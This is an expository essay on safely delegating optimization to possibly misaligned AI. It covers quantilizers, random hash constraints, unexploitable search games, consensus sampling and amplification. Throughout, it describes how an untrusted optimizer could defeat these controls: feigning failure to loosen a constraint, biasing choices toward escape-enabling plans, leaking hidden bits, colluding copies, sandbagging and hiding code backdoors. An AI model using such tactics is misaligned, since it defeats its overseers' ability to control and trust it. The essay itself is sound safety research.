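An overseer can delegate a search over a model's weights, its outputs, or the instructions in its prompt. Wahi compares the three. All of them can exploit a flawed score, but they have different natural limits. A KL penalty limits training, a cap on the number of candidates limits selection among outputs, and a cap on prompt length or the number of edits usually limits prompt search.

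Unlike the other caps, the cap on prompt edits doesn't limit behavior, because one added line can completely change what a model does, while a page of additions may change almost nothing. An edit limit therefore guarantees none of the bounds above unless somebody also measures how far the outputs have moved. Prompts do have the advantage that people can read and undo changes to them. In one production system that Wahi describes, an automated prompt change raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23 to 80 percent. The new prompt had only adopted vocabulary that the judge rated highly, and the system was no better at identifying defects.

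Wahi shows that if one method can produce every policy that another can, its worst possible policy is at least as bad. This does not make training the most dangerous of the three methods just because it can move a model furthest, since a policy further from the base distribution can be less exposed to errors in the score. In Wahi's example, the score overrates one of three equally likely outputs. A policy 0.28 nats from the base distribution moves away from that output and becomes less exposed to the error, while a policy only 0.013 nats away moves toward it and becomes more exposed.

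Combining methods weakens the limits. Suppose the overseer first lets a search improve the dispatcher model's prompt and then takes the best of ten programs. Taking the best of ten makes a disaster at most ten times as likely as it was for the model with its new prompt, but that model may already produce disasters far more often than the original did. Adding the KL divergences of the two steps doesn't solve this, because the divergence between the final result and the original model can be larger than their sum. An overseer who wants the guarantee has to compare the final result with the original base distribution.

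### What the starting point must provide

All the methods so far assume a safe base distribution, and none of them creates one. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider this the main problem with quantilizers. The base distribution must be safe to sample from at random, and a random pick from its top 1 percent must be likely to solve the task. Imitating experienced dispatchers may meet both conditions for writing van programs, but there is nobody to imitate for a task that no person has done.

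Safety is also hard to measure at the level the bounds require. *Embedded Agency* compares a quantilizer to someone who picks an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The comparison is fair, but somebody has to know how many apples are rotten. To be 95 percent confident that disasters occur less than once in a million draws, an overseer would have to examine about three million programs and find no disasters, assuming it can recognize them. An amplified overseer could divide this work among its assistants, and would have to do it only once for each base distribution.

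The base distribution must also contain good answers often enough for a limited search to find them. The proof applies to every output, so the factor that caps the probability of disasters also caps the probability of discoveries. If the dispatcher model writes an excellent new kind of program once in 10,000 attempts, a search that picks the best of 100 attempts will find one only about 1 percent of the time. For an even chance, the overseer needs about 7,000 candidates, and at that strength the risk from the one-in-a-million disaster can reach 0.7 percent. The tradeoff depends on how common excellent candidates are compared with disastrous ones. If they are ten thousand times as common, the overseer can have a good search at very little risk. If they are equally rare, the limit alone cannot separate them, and a safe search will hardly ever find anything new.

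An amplified overseer delegates to a search to get abilities that careful reasoning and imitation seldom produce. A model trained on human play would seldom come up with AlphaGo's move 37, and would even more rarely produce the habits that a learner develops over a million trials. Because weak optimization stays close to what the starting system already does, it is most useful for making that system perform reliably at its current best. How much performance it gives up beyond that has to be measured.

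## Getting a usable answer from an optimizer that is not trusted

Weak optimization requires a safe process to draw candidates from. An overseer may have a very strong optimizer but no safe process that could produce anything comparable. The optimizer may also have its own goals, since a network can acquire them in training. If a trillion van programs score well enough, the optimizer can return one that also serves its own goals, and the overseer can't tell this from the score.

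In *How to safely use an optimizer*, a LessWrong post, Simon Fischer (2024) proposes that the overseer rule out nearly all answers at random, then ask the untrusted optimizer for any good answer among the rest. If dangerous answers are much rarer than good ones, the random cut will probably remove every dangerous answer and leave some good ones.

### The random constraint

The overseer first sets a threshold and counts every answer that scores better than it as acceptable. This gives up the best possible answer in exchange for a large set of good ones. Let S be the set of acceptable answers and D the set of dangerous answers in S.

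Next, the overseer picks a whole number m and draws a random hash function h, which assigns each possible answer a whole number from 0 to m − 1. It then asks the optimizer for an acceptable answer x with h(x) = 0. The overseer checks both conditions itself, so the optimizer gains nothing by ignoring them.

Choosing the surviving answers completely at random would take a separate random draw for every possible answer, far too many to make or store. A hash function needs only a short random description. Fischer requires that each answer be equally likely to get any of the m values, and that the values of any two different answers be independent. One standard construction treats each answer, here a program, as a string of bits. The overseer picks a random selection of positions in the string, adds up the bits there plus one more random bit, and notes whether the total is odd or even. Repeating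 this 27 times with fresh random choices gives 27 binary digits, or about 134 million possible values. An answer survives only if all 27 totals are even.

Each dangerous answer survives with probability 1/m. The chance that at least one survives is no more than the sum of these probabilities, so

P(some dangerous answer survives) ≤ |D|/m.

The bound for acceptable answers takes one more step. The number of survivors has mean μ = |S|/m. Since any two answers get independent values, the variances add up, and the total variance is |S|·(1/m)·(1 − 1/m), which is less than μ. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that a quantity lands at least a distance t from its mean to its variance divided by t². Having no survivors means landing exactly μ below the mean, so

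P(no acceptable answer survives) ≤ μ/μ² = m/|S|.

Suppose there are 10¹² acceptable van programs, 10⁴ of them dangerous, and the overseer sets m to 10⁸. The chance that any dangerous program survives is at most 10⁴/10⁸, or one in ten thousand. The chance that no acceptable program survives is at most 10⁸/10¹², also one in ten thousand. About 10,000 acceptable programs remain, and with 99 percent probability the number is between 9,000 and 11,000.

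These bounds hold however clever the optimizer is, even if it knows the hash function, because it cannot return a dangerous answer that meets the constraint if none exists. The sum of the two bounds is smallest when m is √(|D|·|S|), as in the example, and equals 2√(|D|/|S|). The best guarantee therefore depends only on the share of acceptable answers that are dangerous. If that share is one in a hundred million, the two risks add up to at most one in 5,000, but if it is one in a hundred, the lowest bound on their sum is 20 percent.

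### A quantilizer with an adversary inside

When m is close to |S|, only about one acceptable answer survives, so the optimizer has almost no choice and its output is roughly a random draw from all acceptable answers. Fischer points out that this approximates a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over all possible answers and the acceptable set as its top fraction. Other base distributions would require weighting each answer's chance of survival.

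With a smaller m, the optimizer can pick its favorite among the μ or so survivors. If a share p of the acceptable answers has some property, the chance that at least one answer with that property survives is at most p·μ. Best-of-n gives the same bound when n = μ. In the example, the overseer is as safe as if an adversary had drawn 10,000 acceptable programs at random and kept the worst.

Unlike an ordinary quantilizer, this scheme doesn't rely on sampling to find good answers. If only one string in 10⁴⁰ is an acceptable program, random draws won't produce one in practice, but a strong optimizer might. The scheme could therefore deliver answers that no trusted process would find, which an overseer needs when it is stuck behind an obstruction. But the overseer has to believe that a typical acceptable answer is harmless, even though no person has ever written one like it.

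Researchers usually propose weak optimization to remedy a flawed score. Fischer wanted to show that it can also help when the score is right but the optimizer is pursuing something else. But if the threshold for an acceptable answer is so high that most answers meeting it exploit a flaw in the score, a randomly chosen one probably will too.

### Choosing m

The overseer needs m to be much larger than |D| and much smaller than |S|, but knows neither number. Fischer admits having no concrete method for choosing m but expects a wide margin for error. On this view, an answer is dangerous only if it is highly optimized for some other goal, and such answers are rare. For example, a van program that would let an AI take over the world should be extremely unusual. To estimate |S|, the overseer might study easier problems whose solutions it already knows.

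Suppose the overseer asks for a program with m = 10⁸ and the optimizer reports that it found nothing. Acceptable programs may be scarcer than expected, or the optimizer may be lying so that the overseer will try a smaller m. At m = 10⁴, one dangerous program survives on average, and at 10³ about ten do. The optimizer can therefore keep reporting failure until the constraint is loose enough for a dangerous program to pass, and then return that program.

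One commenter suggested starting with a very large m when asking for a formal proof and lowering it until a proof appears. Fischer thought the scheme would work well for proofs but repeated the warning about lowering m. The commenter replied that an overseer whose optimizer is withholding answers should stop using it, which is sound advice if the overseer can tell that this is happening. Comparing several optimizers would help, because an answer from one would expose any others that withheld theirs. To avoid being caught, they would all have to withhold their answers. Fischer worries that sufficiently capable optimizers might do this by reasoning alike, and this seems especially likely if they are copies of a single model.

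Another commenter, Lucius, noted that an optimizer can influence the world one bit at a time by choosing which questions to answer, even if every answer it gives is harmless. Fischer agreed, and thought the total influence could grow large if the overseer asks many questions.

The constraint also makes the search harder. An optimizer that searched by trial and error would need about m times as many attempts, 100 million times as many in the example. Researchers have long used random hash constraints to draw nearly uniform samples from the solutions of logic problems. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) credits Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank with showing that this can work in theory, given a powerful enough solver, but notes that the extra constraints make the problems slower to solve. Fischer replies that a limited optimizer may not need so strict a constraint, since it might be enough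 to make the dangerous survivors too hard to find. That works only if the constraint makes dangerous answers harder to find at least as fast as it does acceptable ones, an assumption that Fischer had not explored in detail.

A commenter raised the related difficulty that developers would normally train the weakest system that can do the job, so a harder job would require a stronger and possibly more dangerous one. Fischer answered that developers may not be able to tell how weak a system is, especially if it pretends to be weaker than it is.

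### When dangerous answers are common

Everything so far depends on dangerous answers being rare. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, disputed this in the comments. A plan can be unsafe because of what it leaves out, and Gwern argued that insecure plans vastly outnumber secure ones, since security takes deliberate work. In Gwern's story, researchers ask an AI for a plan to cure cancer. They repeat the request dozens of times, inspect every step and find nothing suspicious. They run the plan, and overnight somebody copies the AI from a database that still has its default password. No version of the plan mentioned changing the password, because the researchers had asked only for a cure.

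Fischer accepted the distinction between harmful steps and harmful omissions but thought eliminating harmful steps would be extremely useful, because the overseer would then face accidents and human thieves instead of a superintelligent opponent. The overseer could keep the optimizer off the internet and carry out the plan on a different machine. Gwern replied that people had once expected to keep language models off the internet too. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests support Gwern, since the testers wrongly believed they had isolated the models.

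Gwern then argued that even a small malicious choice could matter. Suppose the cancer plan can use either of two popular databases, MongoDB or PostgreSQL, and MongoDB is much more likely to leak. An optimizer trying to escape needs only to choose MongoDB every time, and it can give true reasons for doing so.

A commenter objected that the scheme doesn't let the optimizer set a bit of its choosing. If two answers survive, it can only return one of two random plans or nothing, and both plans may use the same database. This is correct but not very reassuring. If half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, an optimizer choosing between two survivors can return one that does 75 percent of the time, and with seven survivors it can do so 99 percent of the time. An overseer who wants to be fairly sure of getting any answer must leave at least several survivors. The van example leaves 10,000, enough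 to settle about 13 such choices.

The constraint protects against rare dangers but does almost nothing about common ones. Most acceptable van programs would probably handle customers' addresses carelessly, because the simulator counts only minutes and late parcels. To prevent this, the overseer has to change what counts as acceptable. Fischer suggests adding penalties for side effects, which should be easier to design when nobody is searching for ways around them.

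The dispute depends on which tasks the overseer wants done. Fischer accepts that the scheme fails for goals so ambitious that a large fraction of successful plans would involve seizing resources or freeing the AI, and considers this a limit of weak optimization in general. Another commenter doubts that dangerous answers are rare for any task big enough to change the world's situation, since such tasks tend to involve very powerful technology. The same commenter thinks the scheme looks very useful for anything less ambitious. It may work best for ordinary software, because a backdoor that relies on an obscure compiler bug should be very rare among the correct ways to write a program.

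### Unexploitable search

The same program can be written in a vast number of ways. If every van program contains 40 places where a space may or may not appear, each program exists in about 10¹² versions, and a saboteur can adjust the spacing of a dangerous one until its hash is zero. The proof still holds, because all these versions count as dangerous answers, but an overseer who chose m by counting each program only once would have set it far too low. The overseer could hash a standardized form of the code, with spacing and names fixed, but the saboteur could still vary many less superficial choices.

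Pfau and Irving (2025) reject hash constraints for this reason in *Unexploitable search*. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where they work, expects in its research agenda that the number of valid solutions to an open-ended task will grow exponentially with the length of the input. Pfau and Irving estimate that controlling the choices in realistic code could take a constraint of thousands of bits, and they know of no efficient way to find answers that satisfy one. Trial and error would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts to satisfy a 1,000-bit constraint.

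In some tasks, one bad answer does little harm but a consistent pattern across many answers could do a lot. A model that writes code every day might write only correct code but always choose the versions that make a later break-in easier. It could be optimizing for a second, secret objective, or using its choices to send a hidden message. The overseer wants the model to choose among equally good answers in a way that serves no such purpose.

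Training methods that reward randomness may not be enough. With perfect training, some of them yield a model that gives each answer with probability proportional to its score, which leaves no room for a hidden preference. But Pfau and Irving expect perfect training to be out of reach in most cases, and an imperfectly trained model can look random by varying variable names while it sabotages every program in the same way.

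One proposal is a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil". Alice, the model that the overseer wants to use, then answers the question. If Bob's rule does not label her answer evil, she wins. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and his rule does not label evil.

Suppose Alice's van programs always send customers' addresses to an outside mapping service. Bob can label every program that does this as evil and produce an equally good one that does not, so Alice keeps losing until she varies her programs, even if nobody knew in advance that the mapping service was a problem. If every good program needed the outside service, Bob could not produce an equally good alternative, and Alice would lose nothing by using it.

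Pfau and Irving sketch a proof for players with unlimited computation and answers that are either good enough or not. Say there are N good-enough answers. Bob's best strategy is to pick one of them at random and label all the others evil, because if he favored some answers, Alice could win more often by giving the one he picked most often. Alice then wins only if she gives the answer he picked, which happens with probability 1/N whichever of the N she gives. She must give all N equally often, because if she gave one less often, Bob could win more often by always picking it. Neither player can do better by changing strategy, and no other pair of strategies has this property.

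How safe this makes Alice depends on what the N answers are like. The post assumes that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score, as it would if every bad answer were a good one with a small, removable flaw. It concludes that at least half of Alice's answers are good. This also requires that different bad answers have different good neighbors. If a saboteur can spoil each honest program in a thousand ways, nearly all of the N answers are bad, and a random choice among them is probably bad too.

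Pfau and Irving set a bad-answer rate of one half as only a first target. They acknowledge that perfect training for randomness would reach the same result, but they hope the game gets close to it faster. Bob's rules could come from short prompts, and an answer would count as evil if the prompt makes it less likely. A short prompt can describe a security flaw but not an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Bob would ignore variation that doesn't matter. Pfau and Irving have not shown that this works when the players have limited computation. The game also creates a new risk that Alice and Bob cooperate if both are misaligned.

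A commenter named Ryan argued that the game would teach an honest model to misbehave. If Bob's rules do identify sabotage, he can reverse one so that it labels honest work evil. He then beats an Alice who is always honest by producing a sabotaged program that scores just as well. Her best defense is to sabotage about half the time.

One of the pair replied that Bob would usually prefer finer rules, most of which have nothing to do with safety, and that it is harder to get a good score through sabotage than through honesty. On this account, the game mainly needs to stop Alice from pursuing the same hidden goal across many questions. The same person conceded that making all sabotage rare would require a very strong assumption about the available rules, and that this assumption probably fails for backdoors in code. I think Ryan's objection therefore still holds wherever a single backdoor is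 enough.

Ryan preferred to keep the model close to what a person would do. A person would take over at points partway through the AI's work and continue it, and training would penalize the AI's KL divergence from such continuations. The human continuations would again provide a trusted base distribution. The reply was that this would limit the model to roughly human ability and require a steady supply of skilled people, which the institute did not want to assume for advanced AI research.

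Pfau and Irving described a test that would persuade them. Researchers would train a model to write code with security flaws, then train it on the game and see whether a reasonable amount of this further training makes the flaws as rare as they were before the first round. In August 2025, UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* still knew of no prior work testing the game or its rivals.

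*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) argues that one of those rivals, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, has a problem: the objective itself reduces variety, whichever training algorithm is used. Rescaling the rewards spread the model's answers over all the high-scoring regions and improved both variety and performance in language models and models of chemistry. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to choose evenly among good answers, but the models in these experiments were not trying to hide anything.

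### Agreement among several models

An overseer with several models can assume that some of them are safe, without knowing which, instead of assuming that dangerous answers are rare. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and computes the probability of that answer under each model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and after R failures it gives no answer.

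Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third proposes a van program with a hidden backdoor. The third model had a one in a thousand chance of writing it, and the others one in a trillion. Once the program is proposed, the algorithm has about a three in a billion chance of accepting it. In general, the chance that a given round returns a particular answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which cannot exceed the average for the safe models. Over R rounds, the risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safe models. With R = 100 and safe models that go wrong once in a million answers, the risk is at most one in 10,000. Kalai and colleagues also show that an answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of hidden information, or about 6.7 bits here.

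The guarantee doesn't require anyone to recognize a backdoor, which matters because some backdoors provably can't be detected by inspection. But the models must overlap, meaning that they often give the same answers with similar probabilities. If each round has a 5 percent chance of accepting an answer, 100 rounds fail to produce one only 0.6 percent of the time, but at 0.1 percent they fail 90 percent of the time. Even harmless language models may overlap very little. Copies of one model would overlap well but would probably share its faults.

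For a delegated search, the most serious drawback is the loss of discoveries. If only the strongest model can come up with an excellent program, the other models assign it a tiny probability and the algorithm almost always rejects it. Kalai and colleagues consider this loss unavoidable, because the only model that can find such a program could also be the malicious one.

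## Whether many limited searches add up to one strong search

The limits described so far apply to one search at a time, but an amplified overseer would run many. Any of its assistants may order a search, and the results help to train the next model, which takes part in further searches. A long series of weak searches might therefore amount to a strong one, which would give the overseer the ability it was looking for but perhaps also bring the danger it was trying to avoid.

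### How much a safe method may cost

Christiano wants a safe method to keep pace with the unsafe one, and he also wants its overhead, as a proportion of the unsafe method's cost, to shrink toward zero as systems grow. For example, the unsafe method might cost $1 million for a small model and $1 billion for a large one. If safety adds $200,000 to the first and $20 million to the second, the overhead falls from 20 percent to 2 percent. He would be pessimistic if the overhead stayed at a constant proportion, such as one or ten times the cost of the unsafe system. If it grew faster than that cost, he would consider the approach doomed.

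Saunders (2018) explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that amplification is meant only to match some known, unsafe learning algorithm. It need not solve every problem that a person can solve, and it may still make catastrophic mistakes. Christiano wants a safe version of the optimization that a reinforcement learning algorithm performs, which excludes whatever the trained agent later decides to do. For example, an agent might decide to build another AI, but a trustworthy person in its place would face the same risk.

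Some readers doubted that even this was achievable. One commenter on Christiano's early writing considered a strict form of amplification, in which every distillation step uses supervised learning that people can trust. The commenter gave developers a 5 percent chance of building a general AI this way in at most twice the time an unrestricted project would need, and a 60 percent chance of doing so in at most 100 times as long. These are one person's guesses, but they leave little chance that the overhead shrinks to zero.

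### Insight without inspection

In 2018, Wei Dai asked Christiano whether amplification could reproduce creative insight, as when a solution suddenly comes to mind after months of thinking about a problem. Dai supposed that the brain develops heuristics for the problem and uses them to guide a search through possible solutions. People can't inspect these heuristics, so they can't divide them among assistants. An overseer without them would have to try possibilities blindly, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

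Saunders thought that human creativity usually gives acceptable results because hidden heuristics steer people toward harmless solutions and nobody can search for very long. As he understood it, Christiano's plan was to use whatever heuristics people can describe, limit the search, and accept worse answers to keep the system under control. Dai objected that such a system would lose to one trained by reinforcement learning in a series of increasingly complex virtual environments, where it could develop its own heuristics.

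Christiano hoped to avoid that loss. He argued that if a reinforcement learning agent can learn to be creative, an amplified agent can too, because the overseer can run the exponential search inside the amplification step. Amplification then has the same structure as reinforcement learning. He thought it was easy to match the ability this way but hard to do so "without introducing malign optimization". Dai did not see why even matching the ability would be easy, since an exponential search would be exponentially slow.

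### Searching a little and learning the result

Christiano answered with the example of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. He had described its Go-only predecessor in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). AlphaGo Zero learns one function that predicts which move it will choose and another that predicts who will win. Before each move, it searches possible continuations for 1,600 steps, guided by both functions. Training then teaches the first function to predict the result of the search directly. The next search starts from a better guess and finds a better move, which the function learns to predict in turn.

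In each search, the program explores only a small part of the tree of possible games. It then trains a model to imitate the result quickly but imperfectly, and uses that model at the leaves of the next search, which in effect reaches deeper.

Saunders worked out how this could apply to a search over strings of bits. Suppose the parcel company has 100 parcels and two vans, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to load them, or about 10³⁰. A search can easily try all 1,024 ways of assigning ten parcels. In the first round, it does this for many cases in which the other 90 parcels are already in the vans, and the developers train a model to predict in one call how well the last ten can be loaded. In the second round, 20 parcels remain. The search tries all 1,024 ways of assigning ten of them and uses the model to predict how well the other ten can be loaded. After ten rounds, the model can make this prediction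 for all 100 parcels. If each round trains on a million cases, the whole process takes about ten billion calls, which is a lot of computation but possible.

The model's predictions only approximate the search they replace, and the errors build up with each distillation. If each distillation causes the model to miss a good arrangement 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the model finds it only about 60 percent of the time after ten distillations. The method also needs patterns that a model can learn. Saunders gave an example of a task without them, which is finding a string that a cryptographic hash function turns into a given value. He did not count this against amplification, since people can't do it either.

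Unlike most tasks, Go also always produces a winner, even if both sides play randomly. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, illustrated why this matters with an imaginary Go network that improves its move somewhat if it runs for longer. Developers might train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 passes, then repeat the process. If nothing outside the loop scores the moves, the result can only be the move that the original network would eventually have reached. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

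Christiano had also written that using AlphaGo Zero's kind of search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a system "think longer" might preserve it. The pattern therefore shows how an overseer could carry out a deep search, but not that the search would be safe.

### Whether shortcuts carry over to longer problems

Dai thought that a model's shortcuts might be useless in the next round. Suppose the task is to find a bit string s that passes a test together with a given string t. While learning short problems, the model discovers that the first bit of s nearly always shows whether t has an odd or even number of ones. The overseer then splits a longer problem into finding a solution that begins with 0 and finding one that begins with 1. Both subproblems already fix the first bit, so the shortcut no longer saves any work. The overseer can't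 apply it either, because it is hidden in the model's weights.

Saunders proposed that the overseer first ask how likely a search from each starting point is to succeed. A model that has learned the shortcut would give very different answers for 0 and 1, and the overseer could search the more likely side first. AlphaGo Zero uses its prediction of the winner in the same way. Asking this first shortens the average search but does not improve the worst case.

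Dai replied that the shortcut might take another form, such as running some algorithm on t to produce a list of guesses and then checking them in order. Saunders answered that only some shortcuts have to carry over, as long as each round's search can go deeper than the last. He added that a model that can run the algorithm on short problems might also run it on longer ones, but admitted that standard reinforcement learning models were bad at this. At some levels of ability, then, an unsafe agent might solve a problem that a safe one could not.

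*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for Saunders's second answer. In the paper, models learned from their own solutions to gradually harder problems. They went from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers with no sign of leveling off. In some cases, keeping only the correct solutions made performance on harder problems improve exponentially from round to round. But addition follows the same rule at every digit, so it is close to the best case for extending a method to longer problems. The result provides little evidence about tasks in which long problems require ideas that short ones don't.

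### A box that can maximize anything

Christiano later reduced the competitiveness problem to a toy model called Opt, in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*. Opt is a magic box that takes a program for scoring strings of n bits and returns the highest-scoring string, using about as much compute as n evaluations of the program. Trying every string would take 2ⁿ evaluations.

An unsafe AI needs only two calls to Opt. The first finds a program that predicts the data from the AI's sensors, including the channel that delivers its reward. The second finds the policy that earns the most reward according to those predictions. The resulting AI might well gain influence over the world to secure its reward. A safe competitor must also use Opt, because otherwise it would have to do the exponential search itself.

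Amplification does badly here because it trains a sequence of agents, each of which helps to supervise the next. Ten rounds require ten calls to Opt, while the unsafe design requires two. Christiano noted an exception when each policy has twice as many bits as its supervisor. Each round then takes half as much computation as the next, so the total is only about twice that of the last call. Even so, he thought a solution for Opt would probably avoid amplification altogether.

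Ordinary machine learning improves a model in many small steps, so the current model can help judge the next step, and developers don't need a separate full training run for every round. Dai asked what would stop a step from making the model worse at judging. Christiano suggested training on a mixture, perhaps half the task itself and half the smaller questions involved in judging it. He saw two difficulties. The judging questions keep changing as the model changes, and learning both halves must not be much harder than learning the task alone.

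Opt also shows a limit on checking one search with another. As a commenter pointed out, Opt can look for an input on which a given policy behaves badly, if someone can write a program that recognizes bad behavior. But it can't look for the policy whose worst-case behavior is best, because the program that scores policies would have to call Opt. The overseer can therefore reject any policy that fails the check, but it may end up with no policy to run.

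Christiano considered a single step of ordinary training very similar to generating some options and choosing the best one. He thought it would be surprising if only the first could be made safe, though he allowed that a long sequence of steps might help. A long sequence can also make things worse.

### How selection compounds

Suppose a developer takes the best of 100 answers, trains a model to produce such answers, and then takes the best of 100 from the new model. If the training is perfect, the result is the same as taking the best of 10,000 from the original model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule that distilling best-of-n M times in a row is equivalent to best-of-nᴹ. Quantilizers compound in the same way, since the top 1 percent of the top 1 percent is the top 0.01 percent.

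Ten rounds of best-of-100 can therefore raise an answer's probability by a factor of up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. The table shows how likely the dispatcher model's one-in-a-million disaster becomes if the simulator gives disastrous programs the highest scores.

| Rounds of best-of-100 | Equivalent single search | Chance of a disastrous program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 100 | 0.01 percent |
| 2 | Best of 10,000 | 1 percent |
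| 3 | Best of a million | 63 percent |
| 4 | Best of 100 million | Almost certain |

Adding up the KL divergences again understates the total. Ten rounds of 3.6 nats each add up to 36 nats, but the final model's KL divergence from the original is 45 nats.

Real distillation is imperfect, and an answer with a probability of one in 10²⁰ would never appear among the training examples, so a search could not select it. Selection would mostly strengthen tendencies that are already common. If the simulator ignores parking time, the winning programs in each round will tend to schedule slightly more stops than a driver can make. The next model learns this tendency, and its winning programs schedule even more stops.

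Sessa and colleagues deliberately compound many small selections, because drawing huge numbers of candidates would take too much computation. Their method repeatedly trains a model to match the better of two samples from an "anchor", a slightly older copy of itself. In their summarization experiments, the score stopped rising under single-stage training toward the best of 4, 8 or 16 samples, but kept rising under the repeated method. Google used a version of the method to train some of its open Gemma models. Sessa and colleagues describe it as a form of iterated amplification in which the amplification step generates several answers and compares their scores.

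The penalty for moving away from the anchor slows the model down, but it doesn't limit how far the model eventually goes, because the anchor moves with the model. Sixty-seven perfect rounds of choosing the better of two would apply more selection than ten rounds of best-of-100, even though no single round looks strong.

### How risk adds up

Risk also grows when the overseer runs many separate searches without training on the results. Best-of-100 limits the chance of a disastrous program to one in ten thousand per call. A company that orders a new program every day for each of its 100 depots makes 10,000 calls in 100 days. The bound on the total risk is then 1, which guarantees nothing. If the calls are independent and each carries the full permitted risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent.

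If an amplified overseer splits a single question into ten parts, and keeps splitting each part into ten until there are four levels of parts, the bottom level has 10,000 calls.

Suppose the company wants to use best-of-100 and keep the total risk over 10,000 calls below one in a thousand. Then no more than one in a billion draws from the base distribution can go wrong. Confirming that would require testing about three billion programs, a thousand times as many as confirming a rate of one in a million.

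Christiano hoped that groups of copies could be more reliable than any single copy. If a copy fails on one day in a million, a majority vote can make the group fail far less often. He added that voting doesn't help if the same input, such as a clever argument, misleads every copy. A search that selects for high scores tends to find such inputs, so the copies that grade its result are likely to make the same mistake.

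### Whether the overseer should run the search

In a later exchange, Christiano and Dai discussed whether limiting searches was worth the trouble. Christiano thought two methods might help stop reinforcement learning from exploiting the overseer's mistakes. One was a KL limit that keeps the model near its starting point. But he considered searching over many actions for the one with the highest estimated value a very good algorithm, which an AI must be able to use to compete. Iterated amplification also optimizes, since it amplifies whatever optimizing the people in it do. The overseer's flaws therefore need fixing whether or not developers limit the training.

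Dai thought it mattered whether an overseer or a training process ran the search. An overseer knows the situation that calls for a search, so it can choose how many candidates to test and avoid generating those likely to trigger a flaw in the scoring. On a snowy day, for example, it might notice that the simulator's travel times are unreliable and compare ten programs instead of 100. A training process applies the same limits everywhere, and its designer chooses them in advance.

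Dai's argument is convincing for a single search, as long as the overseer has some idea of where its scoring is weak. But it doesn't stop optimization from compounding over successive searches. If the developers train the next model on the results of the overseer's limited searches, the next overseer starts from an already optimized model and may judge its own search to be modest.

Christiano's main hope for fixing the flaws was to show each copy only a small piece of a question, so that no single input could mislead it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* reports his guess that a set of about 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. These sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English text. Dai worried that people would also make mistakes when breaking up tasks, much as programmers do.

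An overseer that is restricted from ever seeing a whole sentence can't use the unspoken knowledge that people rely on to translate it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggests that the system might recover some of the lost performance by searching over possible solutions. The restriction, which is meant to make searches safe, would then make the overseer more dependent on them.

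### Harmless parts, harmful whole

An overseer can also run a strong search without deciding to. Yudkowsky's objection to amplification was that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. His counterexample is a group of good people who together operate a Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation. Each person reads a symbol, follows a rule and writes another symbol. If the machine is running a dangerous program, the people's goodness does not affect it, because none of them understands what the program does. Even if they were free to break the rules, they would not know when to do so.

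Many limited searches could add up to one strong search. In planning van deliveries, for example, one assistant could suggest swapping two parcels, another could run the simulator on both plans, and a third could keep the better plan and pass it on. Each assistant does no more than a simple comparison, but after ten million rounds they have together run a strong search against a flawed simulator, even though no one asked for one.

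Two questions may be enough to add up to a strong search. In an example from Saunders, an overseer who wants to know what action the user would like first asks what the user's values are, then asks which action is best according to those values. Each question seems harmless, but together they optimize for an imperfect description of the user's values.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out dangerous optimization together, and his case for amplification did not rest only on the agents meaning well. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimizing internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimization, and repeat. Yudkowsky doubted that this was possible for hard problems. He imagined assistants who each live for one day, long enough to learn algebra but nothing further. He did not see how they could invent an advanced method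 for training neural networks except by blindly running a program that understood more than they did. Christiano thought the disagreement was about how far people can break down thinking, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks.

It looks difficult to design a system that cannot run hidden programs. One commenter argued that any system of small steps flexible enough to answer general questions can probably run arbitrary programs, including one an attacker has hidden in a question. Saunders added that the less each copy sees, the harder it may be for the group to notice one.

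### Mild searches that launch strong ones

A similar worry predates amplification. *Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, a site that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes an AI that paints one car pink and then stops, instead of using every available resource to make sure the car is pink. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected value is above a threshold, is a natural design for such an AI, but it would also accept a plan that far exceeds the threshold, or a plan to build a maximizer to do the job.

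Stuart Armstrong had made the argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. If a satisficer can change its own code, turning itself into a maximizer may be the simplest way to reach its target, because the maximizer will then work out the complicated plan for getting there. A commenter gave an example in which it is the only way. Sally wants an expected value of at least nine paperclips. On a game show, she tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses them she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so her expected value before the toss is 8.5. As a maximizer, she would refuse them and get ten, which raises her expected value to 9 and meets her target.

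The title of Armstrong's post overstates the general argument. Commenters pointed out that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, and Armstrong replied that it has no reason not to.

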